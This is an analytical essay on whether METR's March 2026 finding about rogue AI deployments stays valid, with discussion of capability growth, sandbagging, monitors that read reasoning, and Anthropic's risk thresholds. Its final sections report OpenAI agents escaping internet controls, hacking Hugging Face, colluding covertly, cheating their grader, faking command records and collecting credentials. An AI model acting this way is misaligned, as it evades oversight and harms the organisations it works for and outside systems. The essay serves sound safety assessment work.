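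The agents' weaknesses mattered more to this conclusion than their strengths. They could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or a good understanding of an opponent, and hiding from a determined investigator requires all three. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. It also found that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read the reasoning would probably work. Although agents often deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish a hard task, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

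If agents could start a small rogue deployment in March, more capable agents presumably still can, unless the companies have improved their safeguards. But the finding that agents could not make such a deployment robust becomes weaker evidence about current agents with each new model.

The finding also depended on the companies' cooperation. They could still withdraw quietly after METR had written its private report on each of them. A company that disliked its report could have left, so the public might never have seen a much worse result. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

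### Carrying the finding forward

Anyone who uses the March finding as reassurance in December relies on an argument like the one below. X stands for something dangerous, such as hiding a large rogue deployment from an investigation.

1. On the test date, agents could not do X.
2. The skill that X requires has since grown by at most a factor of G.
3. The safety margin on the test date was larger than G.
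4. Agents have not become more inclined to attempt X, and the safeguards against it have not become weaker.

If all four premises are true, agents still cannot do X. The safety margin here is the skill that X requires divided by the skill agents had on the test date.

Suppose, using invented figures, that hiding a rogue deployment from a company's investigators is as hard as a 60-hour task, and that in March the best agent could do 6-hour tasks of this kind half the time. The margin in March was then a factor of 10. If that task length doubles every 110 days, as METR's time horizons do, it grows by a factor of 5.3 by 6 December, to 32 hours, which is still short of the 60 hours needed.

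If a skill doubles every *d* days, a margin of *M* lasts *d* × log₂ *M* days. A tenfold margin lasts a year, until March 2027, if the skill doubles every 110 days. If the skill doubles every 55 days, the margin lasts until mid-September 2026.

METR gave no figure for the margin in its March conclusion. But it expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, which suggests it thought the margin was small compared with that increase. Using the finding as reassurance in December therefore goes against METR's forecast.

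### Whether agents really could not do it

A later jump in ability doesn't affect the claim about what agents could do in March, but that claim could have been wrong from the start. Stealth and strategic judgement have no standard test, so METR had to judge them from a few challenges, and a failed test may reflect the tester's tools more than the model's ability.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, said that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) responded that very expensive elicitation, such as running the model 1,000 times and choosing the answer by vote, might make it reliable on many hour-long software tasks. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because such methods were impractical and because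 dangerous sabotage would probably require far more ability than hour-long tasks do. The conclusion therefore held even if Anthropic had underestimated what the model could do on such tasks.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether a model would gain anything by hiding its abilities. Anthropic thought the model would mostly lose, because people would use a seemingly weak model less and give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a misaligned model might want to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity. Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by reading a model's reasoning, but only as long as models write down what they are thinking. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

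### Growth that a trend misses

An estimate of G usually comes from a trend line, which smooths out jumps. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Epoch AI found an earlier jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

One such jump would overturn the conclusion in the invented example. If agents made six months' progress in two months, they would be four months ahead of the trend. At a doubling time of 110 days, that multiplies the skill by another 2.2. By December it would have grown by a factor of 11.5, and the best agent could do 69-hour tasks. An assessor could allow for this by adding the largest past jump to the trend, but the next jump might be larger.

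Agents can also improve while the model stays the same. New testing software alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon by a third. The tenfold margin in the example would cover a gain of that size, which would raise the growth factor from 5.3 to about 7. It might not cover the gain from many copies of a model learning to work together, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

The argument's most serious gap is that the March finding depended on agents being bad at stealth and strategic judgement, and neither has a known doubling time. Stealth probably improves as the time horizon grows, but it might improve by a tenth or by a factor of four with each doubling of the horizon. Without a unit for stealth, neither G nor the margin can be calculated, so the claim that one is larger than the other is only a judgement.

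In its 2025 review, METR suggested task length as a possible unit. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and METR found "complex" too vague. It proposed that the claim instead specify a length of task that the model could not complete while hiding its reasoning or covering its tracks. An assessor could then repeat the measurement on each new model and see how fast the margin was shrinking.

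Such a scale would still need a stricter meaning of "could not" than METR's chart uses, where a task is out of reach if the agent succeeds less than half the time. With the slope that GPT-5's results imply, an agent with a 6-hour horizon would succeed at a 60-hour task 13% of the time, and one with a 32-hour horizon 37% of the time. To keep the chance below 1%, the task would have to be about 270 times as long as the agent's horizon. These percentages are rough, because METR's curve is least reliable far from its midpoint. A failed attempt may alert the company, so agents can't try as often as they like. But a company that runs thousands of agents can't treat a 13% chance of success as an inability.

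### Inclinations and safeguards

A new training run can make agents more inclined to misbehave without making them more capable, and no capability index would show the change. Developers' own risk estimates give some indication of such changes. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" in the previous report to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

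Safeguards can weaken even if the company doesn't change them. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This is a direct reason to doubt that the March finding still holds, because it relied partly on monitors that read agents' reasoning. Giving agents new tools, such as internet access or the ability to start other agents, can also make them harder to monitor.

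Companies can also improve their safeguards, which would keep an old finding valid for longer. Cotra noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such measures have kept up with the models.

Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly begin to improve themselves much faster. That is a strong objection to a forecast made in March about December, but looking back from December is easier because the months in between have produced new evidence. In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 largely because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. Checking an old finding against later tests and incidents is more reliable than multiplying it by a growth rate.

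### Limits that assessors put on a finding

An assessor can prevent some misuse of an old finding by stating which models it covers. In its 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low and that the same would hold for future models within a specified "scope of applicability". With such a clause, someone only has to check whether a new model is within the scope, rather than repeat the whole assessment for every small update. If the model is outside the scope, the finding does not apply to it.

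METR agreed in October 2025 that the risk was low for Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and any other models within the scope. It separately agreed, using confidential information, that Opus 4.1 was within the scope. Anthropic had redacted its estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into training Opus 4, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR considered these redactions appropriate, and the only ones that mattered to its assessment. The public therefore could not fully check whether a given model met the published rule for being within the scope.

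If an assessment's scope extends to similar models, it can also end up covering models much better than the one assessed. If each new model is only 20% better than the last, each looks similar to its predecessor, but the tenth new model is more than six times as good as the one the assessor examined. Anyone applying the clause has to compare each new model with the original.

A finding can also be limited by tying it to the facts behind it. Anthropic's case in 2025 relied on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. Readers would then know when to stop relying on the conclusion. The claim about long tasks, for example, could not have been relied on for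 the agents METR assessed in March 2026, which were completing projects that take experts days or weeks. METR had reviewed the sabotage report less than five months earlier.

METR's later reviews defined their scope more simply. The one from May 2026 covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and METR added a footnote to the updated version saying that the finding did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. This scope is clear when models can be ranked by capability, but less clear for a model that is weaker overall and better at the one skill that matters, such as hiding its reasoning.

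METR stated the assessment window at the top of the Frontier Risk Report and forecast that the situation would change within months. Readers would have been less likely to overlook a date after which they should no longer rely on the finding.

### Anthropic's early warning threshold

Findings about risk thresholds also go out of date, and one at Anthropic may have done so before it was published. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when it is plausible that the cause is AI automating research, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

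In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added that it was less confident in this assessment than before. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", because the private estimate was so close to 2.

In November, METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. Crossing it means that the safety margin may soon shrink quickly, but is not evidence that the margin has gone. A finding of low risk therefore does not show that a company is still below the threshold.

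Cotra went further, writing on 6 November that, by her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. She cited METR's judgement that progress had roughly doubled (1.9 times on Anthropic's index) and that AI was the main reason it was still so fast. In its S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the American public), Anthropic had said that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

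Part of the disagreement is about what has to double. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7. If AI alone had to cause the doubling, Anthropic would still be below the threshold. But in Cotra's summary, overall progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible explanation, so her reading fits the wording better.

The baseline favours Anthropic. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, including its slow stretch, rather than with the fastest sustained rate in that period. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, the index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If the fastest sustained rate was 18 points a year, recent progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable for October, but the public evidence does not show whether it is correct.

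A large gain in the output of individual researchers would not settle the question either. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could produce. The estimate starts from Anthropic's figure for merged code and assumes that the code is as good as it used to be. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the estimate. Even if it is right, the company's progress would increase by less than its researchers' output.

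Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied to METR's assessment on X. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. That description fits the evidence, but a company that waits for a precise answer will probably pass an early warning threshold before announcing it. Anthropic could avoid this by treating the threshold as crossed once a factor of 2 is plausible. By its own private estimate, that was already the case in August.

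The estimates also kept changing. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5, about six weeks before METR's 1.9. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that a one-month lag in a report would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed quite long. When the figure is this close to the limit, a month-old assessment may no longer show which side of it the company is on.

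### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally, with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports that 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most were trying to cheat on their test by learning how to fool the program that scored it.

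The incident supports METR's forecast that the situation would change within months. It doesn't show that METR was wrong about March, because the model mainly responsible came out of training that OpenAI began in May and June, after METR's assessment window had closed.

Whether this was a rogue deployment is debatable. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, but nobody had permitted what they were doing, and the people responsible for security did not know about it for days. A strict reading of METR's definition would probably exclude it, but the distinction matters little to anyone worried about large groups of agents acting without oversight.

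The evidence on robustness is mixed. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team, unaware that the agents were cooperating, rebuilt the affected system and unintentionally erased their message board. The agents had made another by 8 July, so their cooperation survived. An alert on 19 July led staff to investigate properly and begin stopping the test runs, and OpenAI later quarantined the main model's weights. This is consistent with METR's claim that agents could not withstand a high-priority effort to shut them down, but it is a weak test of that claim because the agents were mostly trying to pass an evaluation, not to keep themselves running.

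Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Measured growth in hacking ability was therefore a reasonable guide to what the agents could do.

Cotra, one of the three people from outside OpenAI who investigated the incident, had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but the agents had cooperated. OpenAI believes that pooling work and computing power made the group far more capable than any single agent. That gain did not require a better model, and METR's time horizons could not have measured it, because the tasks never involve other agents. Cotra also found that agents were willing to risk failing their own tests to help the group, and that they tried to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an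 agent had pretended to run one command while running another. These attempts were small and fairly obvious, but they are evidence of growing skill in the area where METR had found agents weak.

The assumption that inclinations and safeguards had not worsened was also wrong. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. It had also chosen to run the tests with reduced safeguards. The motive was familiar, and The Decoder points out that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in the Frontier Risk Report. The new behaviour was that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That is closer to seeking power than anything METR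 knew of in March outside artificial scenarios, although the group's main purpose was still to cheat on a test.

Cotra's personal impression is that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Nobody has defined a scale for measuring that distance, so this impression can't show how large the safety margin is or how much time is left.

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist as the investigators. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training or the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. Cotra saw no agent succeed in altering its records after the fact, but could not rule out that some did after 13 July.

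OpenAI (2026) described the main model as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. An assessor who tested only models intended for release would have missed it. METR's company-wide method could have covered it, but only if a second round had begun within about four months of the first.
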